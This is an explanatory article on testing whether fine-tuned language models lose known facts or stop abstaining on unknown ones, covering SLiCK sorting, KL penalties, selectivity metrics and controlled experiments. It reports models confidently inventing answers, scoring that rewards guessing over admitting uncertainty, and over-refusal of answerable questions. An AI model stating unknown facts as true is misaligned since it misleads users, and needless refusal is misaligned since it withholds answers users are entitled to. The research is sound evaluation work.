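# Testing whether fine-tuned language models keep known and unknown facts separate

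## What fine-tuning can do to a model's knowledge

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller body of text chosen for a purpose. Organisations use it to adapt a general model to medical, legal or company material. It can also make a model invent answers to questions it used to decline because it didn't know the answer, or get facts wrong that it used to get right. Researchers check for both problems by asking the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning.

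Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, asked Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, but the event came after the model's training data ended, and the model replied that it was not aware of any such announcement. The researchers then fine-tuned several copies of the model, each with a different training method, on 400 question-and-answer pairs about 20 invented contracts between invented companies, unrelated to Farrell or the Vatican. When asked the same question again, six of the copies gave wrong answers: Ringo Starr, George Friedman, Abdul Quader, Randy Castillo, "a 14-year-old boy" and "Abraham Accords". The last answer came from a copy trained with a method meant to teach models to admit ignorance.

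If the contracts had taught the copies a false fact about Farrell, they would probably have tended towards the same name. Their scattered answers look more like guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) saw the same scatter within a single model in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

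Because one question is weak evidence, Shen and colleagues also used 187 questions about things that do not exist, such as the rules of an imaginary sport called ftszeqohwq. They had checked beforehand that the original model could acknowledge its ignorance on such questions. After the contract training, human judges found no valid acknowledgements of ignorance from the copies trained by the two standard methods. The copy that had named Randy Castillo would have looked as bad as the others on the Farrell question alone, but it still declined to answer the 187 questions about 81% of the time. Its training had included examples of proper refusals.

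### How the training works

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete.

Pre-training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its next-token probabilities, by having it predict the next token across a very large collection of text. The model picks up most of its facts at this stage, along with some of its errors. Kalai and colleagues prove a rough lower bound on the error rate for facts that follow no pattern. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, and developers usually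 train it at this stage to decline questions it cannot answer.

Here, "base model" means the model immediately before the fine-tuning under test, and "tuned model" means the same model afterwards. Many papers use "base model" only for a model that has had pre-training alone. Llama3-8B-Instruct had also had post-training, and its polite refusal about Farrell came from that stage. Fine-tuning on the contract data then undid the refusal.

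Fine-tuning works on examples that each pair a prompt x with a target reply y. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the usual objective as a search for the parameters Φ that maximise

Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log P_Φ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

For each token in each example's target reply, training raises the probability the model assigns to that token, given the prompt and the reply's earlier tokens.

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a d-by-k weight matrix W₀, LoRA learns a d-by-r matrix B and an r-by-k matrix A, where the rank r is small, and the tuned model uses W₀ + BA in place of W₀. At rank 8, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 65,500 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a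 rank-1 adapter for the whole of Llama-3.1-8B has about three million parameters.

There is some evidence that a small addition such as LoRA leaves the rest of the model mostly unaffected. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT-base on several language tasks in a row, and average forgetting of the earlier tasks was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But BERT is a small, older model that labels text rather than composing replies. The LoRA version also ended with lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%, so part of its advantage may come from having learned less in the first place.

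This protection mostly disappears for facts in models that generate text. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried LoRA at several ranks, and accuracy on old facts ended close to where ordinary fine-tuning left it. The LoRA copy also answered "Ringo Starr." Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets. If so, it can presumably learn just as well to answer every question, whether or not the model knows the answer.

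The objective above does not depend on whether the model already knew the fact. For example, one question of the kind in the contract data asks for the address of Wnzatj SAS in its contract with Jzrcws SA, and the correct reply is 941 Tncnje Way. Before tuning, Llama3 responded with an apology and a remark that the companies appeared to be fictional. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so raising the probability of the address takes probability away from other openings, including the apology. All 400 training pairs have this effect, because every target is an answer rather than a refusal.

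Ordinary fine-tuning data can also train a model to state facts it doesn't reliably know, though less strongly. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) broke the replies in a public set of 3,468 assistant conversations into single claims and tested whether Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pre-trained model, could consistently recall each factual one. The model could recall 79.4% of them, so training on these replies meant teaching it to state the remaining fifth without reliably knowing them. After standard fine-tuning on this set, the model refused only 44% to 57% of unanswerable questions, depending on the type of question.

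The way developers grade models adds to the problem. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than a model gets for admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues point out that under such scoring, a model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. A team that chooses among its fine-tuned versions by accuracy alone will tend to choose one that guesses instead of admitting uncertainty.

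### Two failures with one name

A fact is known if the base model states it correctly and consistently in reply to several versions of the question. A fact is unknown if the base model never states it correctly, or cannot have learned it because it is invented or too recent. Many facts fall between the two, and researchers classify them by repeated questioning. The knowledge boundary is the division between questions a model can answer from what it has learned and questions it cannot. Abstention is a reply such as "I don't know" in place of an answer.

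Fine-tuning can cause errors on both unknown and known facts, and the literature calls both kinds hallucination. In the Farrell case, the base model abstained and the tuned models answered. Kaplan and colleagues instead use the word for a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. The table separates these outcomes by what the base model did.

| Base model | Tuned model answers correctly | Tuned model answers wrongly | Tuned model abstains |
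|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | Fact kept | Lost fact | Over-refusal |
| Abstained | New fact learned, or a lucky guess | Lost abstention (the Farrell case) | Abstention kept |

The table has no row for questions that the base model already answered wrongly. If the tuned model also gets them wrong, fine-tuning did not cause the error. The tuned model's error rate alone cannot show what the training did, because it counts these old mistakes together with lost facts and lost abstentions.

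The double meaning of "hallucination" has led to some loose citation. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) starts from the common conjecture that training a model on facts it lacks teaches it to make ungrounded statements in general. However, its main experiment measures accuracy on test questions that draw on the model's existing knowledge and treats a fall in accuracy as hallucination, so it provides evidence about lost facts. Shen and colleagues cite the study as evidence of lost abstention, but it supports that claim much less strongly.

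Fine-tuning can make a model lose many facts it knew. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on equal parts known and unknown facts, its accuracy on known facts left out of the fine-tuning data fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. Its accuracy stayed level when the training data contained only known facts.

Both failures can occur in the same model. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, used LoRA to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 facts it did not know. The tuned models rarely refused to answer any more. In almost every run, more facts moved to a less reliable category than to a more reliable one.

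They may not have the same cause, though. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Llama model on a general question-answering set until it had mostly stopped abstaining, then restored much of that behavior with only 60 more training updates on examples of honest refusal. On their reading, the tuned model still separated answerable from unanswerable questions internally, but training had damaged its ability to express the difference.

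Such a quick recovery makes it attractive to simply train models to abstain. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes the usual method, which sorts questions by whether the model answers them correctly, then trains it to refuse the ones it gets wrong and answer the others. This risks the outcome in the top right cell of the table. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of abstention in models that receive retrieved documents with each question, includes Trust-Align, a seven-billion-parameter model tuned in a similar way. The tuning raised its rate of correct abstention from 57.0% to 89.7%, but the model then attempted only 42.7% of the questions that did have answers. It declined 401 of those questions, and the model it was tuned from had answered 52.4% of the 401 correctly. Users lose those correct answers, though part of this is by design, because the developers trained Trust-Align to abstain whenever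 the documents lack the answer, while the test also accepts answers from a model's own knowledge.

Selectivity, meaning how much more often a model abstains on unknown questions than on known ones, is therefore a more useful measure than a count of refusals. One of the repair methods that Shi and colleagues compared raised F1, a standard score for spotting unanswerable questions, from 35.5 to 67.0 on questions about invented concepts. But a model that refuses everything scores 66.7 on a test split evenly between answerable and unanswerable questions, and the repaired model refused unanswerable questions only 1.35 percentage points more often than answerable ones.

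### Measuring how far the probabilities have moved

Replies are a coarse record of change, because a refusal can lose most of its probability before the model first fails to produce it. KL divergence compares the probabilities themselves. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

It is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

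Suppose that only two replies to a question are possible, a refusal and a name. The base model gives 0.9 to the refusal and 0.1 to the name, and the tuned model gives 0.2 and 0.8. Then

KL(base‖tuned) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15 nats

KL(tuned‖base) = 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 1.36 nats

The two directions differ because each weights the comparison by the probabilities of the model it starts from. The base-to-tuned value is large mainly when tuning makes a reply that was likely under the base model, here the refusal, much less likely. The tuned-to-base value is large mainly when tuning makes a reply that was unlikely under the base model, here the name, much more likely.

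The difference between the two directions grows as the tuned model's probability of refusing falls. If that probability is only 0.001, the divergence from base to tuned is about 5.9 nats, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The divergence from tuned to base reaches about 2.3 nats and can go no higher, because the base model gave the name a probability of 0.1.

That makes the direction from base to tuned a sensible choice for preserving refusals. Shen and colleagues add the divergence in this direction to the training loss as a penalty, computed on training questions in which an invented name replaces the real subject. Kaplan and colleagues use the same direction but measure from a snapshot of the model taken early in fine-tuning. In practice, the sum covers the model's whole vocabulary at each token position, rather than two finished replies. The divergence also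 doesn't measure whether an answer is true. If the base model gave a wrong name a probability of 0.8, a tuned model with zero divergence from it gives that name 0.8 too.

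## How questions are sorted into known and unknown and how answers are scored

To count lost facts, testers first have to find out which facts the base model had learned. They put each question to the base model many times and count the correct answers. Reading the training data would not be enough, even where the developer publishes it, because a model does not learn every fact in the text.

### Sorting by repeated questioning

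Gekhman and colleagues devised SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), the procedure that Kaplan and colleagues later reused. Gekhman's team applied it to PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had only been pre-trained. Their questions came from EntityQuestions, a public set of short-answer questions made from entries in the Wikidata database, such as "Where is Paris located?"

A model that has only been pre-trained tends to continue a text rather than answer a question, so the researchers put four example questions of the same kind, with their answers, before each question. For instance, a question about one person's occupation followed four examples about other people's occupations. Because the choice of examples can change the model's answer, they asked each question ten times, with a different set of four examples each time.

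Each of the ten prompts yielded 17 answers. One was the greedy answer, for which the software takes the most probable token at every step. The other 16 were random draws at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to sum to one, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and favours the likelier tokens. The researchers compared all 170 answers with the reference answer, accepted only exact matches, and computed two shares:

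P(greedy) = correct greedy answers / 10

P(sampled) = correct sampled answers / 160

One of their questions asks for the capital of Toledo District, in Belize. The correct answer is Punta Gorda, and the model sometimes gave Belmopan, the national capital. Suppose, with made-up counts, that three of the ten greedy answers and 52 of the 160 sampled answers are correct. P(greedy) is then 0.3 and P(sampled) is 0.325. The question belongs in the class MaybeKnown, because the greedy answer is right sometimes but not always. Other counts would put it elsewhere:

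| Correct greedy answers, of 10 | Correct sampled answers, of 160 | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 148 | HighlyKnown |
| 3 | 52 | MaybeKnown |
| 0 | 5 | WeaklyKnown |
| 0 | 0 | Unknown |

The sampled answers affect a question's category only when every greedy answer is wrong. MaybeKnown is therefore a wide class that includes both facts the model gets right nine times in ten and facts it gets right only once.

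Of the 81,700 questions in the training portion, 24% were HighlyKnown, 25% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 34% Unknown. The mix depended heavily on the type of question. For PaLM 2-S, 71% of questions about a work's country of origin were HighlyKnown, compared with only 3% of questions about a musician's record label.

Gekhman and colleagues call the first three classes "known". Here the word means only facts the model states correctly and consistently, so only HighlyKnown qualifies. Kaplan and colleagues also counted only HighlyKnown facts as known. They ran 20 prompts per question, each with three examples, and used only the HighlyKnown and Unknown questions in their main experiments. They trained on some of the HighlyKnown facts and held out others.

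The four classes seem to reflect differences in how firmly a model holds a fact. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on a natural mix of all four and stopped training when the model performed best. It then correctly answered 98.0% of HighlyKnown test questions, 67.6% of MaybeKnown, 14.1% of WeaklyKnown and 1.8% of Unknown.

### What the sorting gets wrong

Exact matching rejects some correct answers. When Gekhman and colleagues read 100 answers that had failed the match, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were more or less specific than the reference. One of their Unknown questions is where Benedict is located, and the reference answer is Hubbard County. That county is in Minnesota, so "Minnesota" would be correct but would fail the match. A model that consistently answered with the correct state would fail all 170 times.

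The test can also miss a fact because 170 answers are too few. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives the right answer with probability 0.1 and a single wrong answer with probability 0.9, and that each answer is one token long. All the greedy answers will be wrong. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the right answer drops to 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.9²), or about 1.2%, so the chance that all 160 samples miss it is about 14%. The fact would then be labeled Unknown, even though the model gives the right answer one time in ten at a temperature of 1.

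Gekhman and colleagues estimate that at most 3% of Unknown questions are mislabelled, because no fine-tuned model in their comparison answered more than 3.2% of them correctly. They also found that using fewer than ten prompts per question raised the share of mislabelled questions. But this check relies on the models' answers after fine-tuning, so it misses facts that a model stores but never outputs.

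Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in *Inside-Out*. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from each of three models with seven to nine billion parameters. On 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong. They then added the correct answer to the candidates and scored them all with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activations. On 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

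One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same code, and Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The model never gave the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The study measures knowledge by pairing each correct answer with each wrong one and counting the pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Here two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs. The correct answer scored higher in three pairs using the model's output probabilities and in all eight using the probe. SLiCK would probably class this fact as Unknown, since exact matching would reject "Volvo" as well as "BMW".

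Whether Gemma "knew" who makes the bus depends on how knowledge is defined. Recognizing a correct answer supplied by a tester is easier than producing it, and a user who asks the question will most likely read "BMW" whether or not Gemma is said to know the answer. For tests of fine-tuning, what the model states is the more practical standard, but a fact that first appears after tuning may have been in the model all along. How often this happens varies by model. The probe found 57% more knowledge in Gemma than the best measure based on outputs, but only 14% more in Llama.

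Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. A model may give the right country for a film because the title is in that country's language, and it will make the same guess with every prompt. Kaplan and colleagues used only types of question on which at least 30% of facts were HighlyKnown. This left the country of a place, the capital of a territory, the language of a work and the country a work came from. Three of the four have a country or a language as the answer, so some of the "known" facts are probably lucky guesses that the model repeats. *Inside-Out* avoided the problem by asking about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess.

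SLiCK also doesn't test whether a model would abstain. Every example in the prompt ends with an answer, which pushes the model to answer too, so "Unknown" means that the model fails to answer correctly under that pressure. An assistant might well say that it doesn't know if asked the same question without the examples, but checking this takes a separate run. The procedure never rewords the question either, so a model can still get a HighlyKnown fact wrong when the question is phrased differently.

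### Questions the model cannot know

Asking about news from after a model's training data ended is one way to rule out hidden knowledge, because the model had no chance to learn the answers. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write such questions for their two models from Wikinews reports of January to June 2025. One question asks what role Rosen Zhelyazkov took on 16 January 2025 (he became Prime Minister of Bulgaria). Llama3-8B-Instruct replied that it could find no information.

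Some news is easy to guess, though. Another question asks whom Steve Witkoff met in Moscow on 11 April 2025. A model might well guess the answer, Vladimir Putin, without knowing about the meeting. If a tuned model did so, the tester would count the guess as knowledge of a new fact. The date in the question can also signal that the event is too recent for the model to know about. A model released in late 2026 has probably been trained on text about all of these events, so the tester has to write new questions for each generation of models.

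Invented subjects remain unknown to models, at least until someone publishes them. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) created 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, 4,000 in all, for research on unlearning, which tries to remove chosen facts from a trained model. GPT-4 wrote the biographies. In a first draft of 50 authors, most had birth years between 1970 and 1980, and the book titles often repeated words like "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". A model could have guessed such details without seeing the data. The researchers therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and seeded the titles with words from real books.

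Even so, Llama-2-7B had a ROUGE-L recall of 0.36 on the questions before any training on them, and Phi-1.5, a smaller Microsoft model, had 0.44. ROUGE-L recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply in the same order. These scores do not necessarily mean that the models guessed the facts. One reference answer reads "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A reply that replaces "Historical Fiction" with "Romance" is wrong but still matches eight of the ten words, for a score of 0.8. Using TOFU to test for unknown facts therefore requires stricter grading.

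PISTOL, the source of the invented contracts on which Shen and colleagues trained their models, has much shorter answers. *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning* (2024) describes building it by laying out a network of contracts between parties, filling in the details at random, and writing questions whose answers contain only the detail asked for. The sample set has 20 sales and employment contracts, according to *Editing as Unlearning* (2025). *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) points out that random details have the advantage of not reflecting GPT-4's tendencies.

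A drawback of names such as Wnzatj SAS is that they look random. A model can pass the test by detecting the strange spelling, as Llama3 may have done, without distinguishing what it has learned from what it hasn't. A model can also get short numerical answers right by luck. A cooling-off period of ten days, for example, is easy to guess.

The cues are even stronger in the 187 questions about nonexistent things that Shen and colleagues used to measure abstention. They credit the set, which was written partly with GPT-4, to *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection*. Its questions contain words such as "imaginary" and "mythical" that show the subject is made up. All the rival methods that Shen and colleagues compared did worse on TOFU and PISTOL questions that the models had not trained on than on the 187. High abstention on the cued questions is therefore weak evidence of how a model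 will respond to questions that look ordinary.

A tester can remove such cues by teaching some invented facts to one copy of a model and withholding them from another. TOFU includes data splits for this purpose. In the largest, one copy trains on 180 invented authors and another on all 200, so the last 20 are unknown to the first copy, although the questions about them look just like the rest. To check that the two copies differed, Maini and colleagues calculated the ratio between the probability each copy gave to wrong answers and the probability it gave to a reworded correct one. For two copies of Llama-2-7B, this ratio differed on the 20 authors' questions by more than chance could plausibly explain (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁹).

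This design gives full control over what a copy has learned, so it is well suited to measuring lost facts. It is less well suited to measuring abstention, because the first copy has trained on 3,600 answers and no refusals and has probably stopped abstaining before the test begins.

Testers can also invent ordinary-looking names and search a large body of text to confirm that none of them appears there. This avoids random spelling and the need to train extra copies of the model. But the search covers only the text the tester has, which is rarely the text the model was trained on, and it can miss other spellings. An ordinary-looking name can also contain information about the thing it names. For example, a model can infer that a drug whose name ends in "-mab" is an antibody, even if the name never appeared in its training data.

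Questions about invented subjects, such as made-up companies, test how a model behaves when everything in the question is unfamiliar. Users are more likely to ask for a detail the model hasn't learned about a familiar person, drug or statute, and the familiar name may prompt it to answer anyway. Gekhman and colleagues decided against invented facts in their SLiCK study partly because most new facts concern a subject the model has already learned something about. For example, it may have learned who Barack Obama is but not where he was born. News questions and SLiCK's Unknown class cover this case better, so a sound test needs some of them alongside the invented subjects.

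### Deciding whether a reply is an abstention

The easiest way to score abstention is to search each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm not familiar with". Shen and colleagues did this, and they also had 20 people with university degrees judge the replies. The judges counted a reply as an abstention only if it clearly admitted a lack of knowledge and the admission referred to the actual question.

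String matching found fewer abstentions than the judges in one model and more in another. For the Llama3 copy that the researchers tuned on the contracts with their own method, string matching found abstention in 83.5% of replies and the judges in 95.4%. For a LoRA copy tuned on the TOFU authors, string matching found it in 21.5% and the judges in 12.7%. The judges' second condition may explain part of this gap, because a bare "I don't know" contains a stock phrase but does not refer to the question.

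One disputed reply concerned the unit price in a contract between Dqchpy Inc and Ixpayl SARL. The model wrote that it would need details from the contract and that without them "it's not possible to calculate the unit price". The reply contained no phrase on the list, so string matching counted it as a failure to abstain. The judges accepted it, which seems right.

Shen and colleagues present a second reply as a success for the judges, but this example is less convincing. When asked who would decide the shipping method under another contract, the model explained standard business practice at length and called Kbyymf SA the seller and Fcgqkv Ltd the buyer. It never said that it did not know the contract. The judges had instructions to reject speculation and vague hedging, and this reply looks like both. Human judgement is better than a phrase list, but it also needs checking, for example by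 having two people judge the same replies independently.

A second language model can judge the answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues used one to compare each answer with the reference, because string matching penalises paraphrases and differences in detail. A model can also judge abstention if it has written rules like those above. It can read thousands of replies cheaply, but it makes errors, so testers need to compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones before relying on the totals.

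Some researchers avoid the difficulty by telling the model how to format its reply. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) told the model to give an answer and then label it "sure" or "unsure", and they counted "unsure" as abstention. Software can score these labels without a judge, but they measure a different behaviour from declining to answer. A model that replied "Ringo Starr, unsure" to the question about Kevin Farrell's announcement would count as having abstained, although it had given the user a false name.

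### Why the abstention rate is not enough

Selectivity is the abstention rate on unknown questions minus the abstention rate on known ones. A model that refuses every question abstains on 100% of the unknown ones, which is the best possible rate, but its selectivity is zero because it also abstains on 100% of the known ones. The table compares five made-up models on 100 known and 100 unknown questions.

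| Model | Abstains on unknown | Abstains on known | Selectivity (points) | Known questions answered correctly | An and Xu's combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Never abstains | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Overcautious | 95% | 60% | 35 | 40% | 0.63 |
| Selective | 80% | 5% | 75 | 90% | 0.85 |
| Selective but forgetful | 80% | 5% | 75 | 20% | 0.31 |

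The overcautious model abstains more often on unknown questions than the selective model does, but it scores lower on selectivity. Selectivity doesn't distinguish between the last two models, because it ignores whether answers to known questions are correct. The forgetful model gets three quarters of those answers wrong.

To account for both problems, An and Xu compute one F1 score for answering and another for abstaining, and the last column gives the harmonic mean of the two. A harmonic mean is an average that stays low if either number is low. Each F1 score is itself the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For answering, precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of known questions it answers correctly. For abstaining, precision is the share of abstentions that fall on unknown questions, and recall is the share of unknown questions on which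 the model abstains. The selective model scores 0.84 for answering and 0.86 for abstaining, which gives a combined score of 0.85.

An and Xu's results show why both abstention and accuracy need to be scored. They tested R-Tuning, an earlier method of training models to admit ignorance. On a set of real Google searches, Llama3 trained with R-Tuning scored 72.0 out of 100 for abstaining, close to the best result in the comparison, but its accuracy fell from 37.1% to 10.8%.

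An and Xu's scheme counts a question as unknown if the original model answered it wrongly, but it has no category for unknown questions that the tuned model gets right. Their method raised Llama3's accuracy on one set from 48.8% to 59.4%, so at least a tenth of the questions there must have moved from wrong to right. A test of domain tuning has to include those cases, because learning new facts is often the purpose of the tuning.

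A simpler combined score needs a different kind of care. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, average the accuracy on answerable questions with the rate of "unknown" replies on unanswerable ones. Refusing everything earns 50 on this scale, and so does answering every answerable question correctly and never abstaining. In general the score equals

50 + (selectivity − percentage of known questions answered wrongly) / 2

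so a reader should measure it from 50 and not from zero. One method in their comparison answered 88.0% of answerable questions correctly but flagged only 13.5% of the unanswerable ones. Its score of 50.7 is barely better than that of a model that refuses everything.

The choice of known questions matters just as much. To check that their method did not cause needless refusals, Shen and colleagues asked the tuned models factual questions such as "Who wrote Romeo and Juliet?" The questions came from a set of 217 about real authors and world facts that is included with TOFU, and the models answered 99.1% correctly on average. A model that had become too cautious would probably refuse questions about less famous facts long before it refused ones about Shakespeare, so the result rules out only severe over-refusal.

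### The smallest adequate test

A tester must ask the model about both known and unknown facts before and after tuning. The known facts should be held out from the tuning data, with some close to the subject of the tuning and others far from it. Maini and colleagues found that this distance matters when they made a model unlearn invented authors. In one run, the model's scores on real authors dropped, while its scores on world facts hardly changed.

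The base model must abstain on the unknown questions, because otherwise the test cannot show whether fine-tuning removed that behaviour. The base and fine-tuned models need the same prompts and settings, which should match those users will encounter. Whoever scores the replies should not know which model produced them.

The "before" score should come from a fresh run of the base model, because reusing the answers that sorted the questions can create a false loss. Suppose a tester keeps every question that the base model got right in a single sampled answer. The "before" score on those answers is automatically 100%, but some of them were lucky, with perhaps a 60% chance of being right on any one attempt. Even the untouched model would score lower on a second try, and that drop would look like a loss from fine-tuning.

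Suppose a test has 200 known and 200 unknown questions. In the fresh run, the base model answers 188 known questions correctly and abstains on six known and 176 unknown ones. It therefore abstains on 88% of unknown questions and 3% of known ones, which gives a selectivity of 85 points. After tuning, the model answers 164 known questions correctly and abstains on two known and 60 unknown ones, so its selectivity is 30 − 1 = 29 points. Both failures have occurred, since accuracy on known facts has fallen from 94% to 82% and selectivity from 85 points to 29.

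Comparing the two models' replies question by question gives a more exact count than comparing their totals. If the base model answers 188 questions correctly and the tuned model answers 164, with 160 in common, the tuned model has lost 28 correct answers and gained four. The totals show only a net loss of 24. The question-by-question comparison also shows how many of the 28 became wrong answers and how many became refusals. Refusals are preferable because a user can recognise them and look up the answer elsewhere.

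## Controlled experiments that vary the share of new facts in training

A test before and after fine-tuning can show that a model lost facts without showing why. The new facts in the training data may be the cause, but any further training might also make a model forget things. To separate these explanations, researchers fine-tune copies of one base model on sets of examples that differ in how many facts are new to it.

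### The original experiment

Gekhman and colleagues used the facts they had sorted with SLiCK to build training sets of 6,142 questions each. They varied the share of Unknown facts and kept the mix of 12 question types the same. The known facts came from all three of the other classes. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set for 50 epochs, or passes through the set, and by the end each copy answered every training question correctly. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the copies had to rely on what they had learned before fine-tuning.

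Copies trained on more Unknown facts scored lower on the test, however long the training lasted, and the largest drop was about 14 percentage points. But a set with more Unknown facts also has fewer known ones, which might have explained the lower scores. The researchers therefore deleted the Unknown facts from each set and trained new copies on the rest. After 50 epochs, the new copies clearly outperformed those trained on the full sets, despite training on fewer examples, so the Unknown facts themselves had lowered the scores.

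Most of that harm came late. The model, PaLM 2-S, learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of development questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the Unknown ones. At that point, deleting the Unknown facts made almost no difference to the test score. Accuracy then fell as the model learned the rest. The researchers fitted a linear equation to the scores from every epoch, and it accounts for 86% of the variation in them:

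test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for Unknown examples. If half the set is known and half is Unknown, then once the model has learned all the known examples and a tenth of the Unknown ones, K is 0.5 and U is 0.05, and the equation gives 40.1%. Once it has learned every example, U is 0.5 and the equation gives 36.4%. The measured drop for such a set was similar, from 43.0% at the best point to 38.8% at the end.

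Accuracy also dropped by up to six points on seven types of question that were not in the training data, including who founded an organisation and who performed a work.

Early stopping, which means keeping the version of the model that scores best on the development questions, therefore prevents most of the loss, as does deleting the Unknown facts. Both work by keeping the model from learning the new facts, which is fine for a team that only wants to change a model's tone or format. A team that fine-tunes to teach new facts gains little from either. Such a team may also choose its stopping point by how well the model answers questions about the new material, which peaks late, after much of the damage. Gekhman and colleagues add that early stopping may work less well when the training covers many tasks on which performance peaks at different times.

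### Facts the model only half knows

To test whether it is safest to avoid Unknown facts and train only on HighlyKnown ones, Gekhman and colleagues trained each copy of the model on a single class of facts, again with 6,142 examples. The table gives the percentage of test questions each copy answered correctly, at its best point and after 50 epochs.

| Training facts | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, best point | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
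|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

MaybeKnown facts made the best training set. The copy trained on them answered 69.9% of MaybeKnown questions correctly, compared with 60.1% for the copy trained on HighlyKnown facts, and did almost as well as that copy on HighlyKnown questions. Training on partly known facts seems to help a model retrieve other partly known facts. The copy trained only on Unknown facts ended up getting 44% of the HighlyKnown questions wrong, although the base model had answered them correctly with every prompt.

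Training on MaybeKnown facts also carries some risk. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-7B on MaybeKnown facts alone, using LoRA, and then sorted all the facts again. Over half of the MaybeKnown facts had become HighlyKnown, but about 21% of the formerly HighlyKnown facts had dropped to a lower class. The drop was 14% for LLaMA3-8B. Some of this movement is noise, because some facts also change class when they are sorted twice with no training in between, but the researchers attribute much of it to the training. They recommend a second round of training that mixes in a sample of HighlyKnown facts.

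### The replication on open models

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, while the model was still learning the format of the task. Its accuracy then fell 15 points as it learned the Unknown facts, and levelled off at 78% once it had learned them. A copy trained on only the 8,000 HighlyKnown facts ended at 95.8%.

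Two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, ended 11 to 12 points below copies trained only on known facts. Accuracy fell more on facts the models knew less reliably. On MaybeKnown questions, it dropped from about 64% to 43% in the small model and by 18 to 19 points in the two larger ones. Testing only the best-known facts will therefore understate how much accuracy is lost in fine-tuning.

Training the small model on known facts alone also lowered its accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions, from roughly 16% to between 4% and 5%, while the copy trained on the full mixture stayed near 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on easy facts makes it harder for the model to recall facts it knows only weakly.

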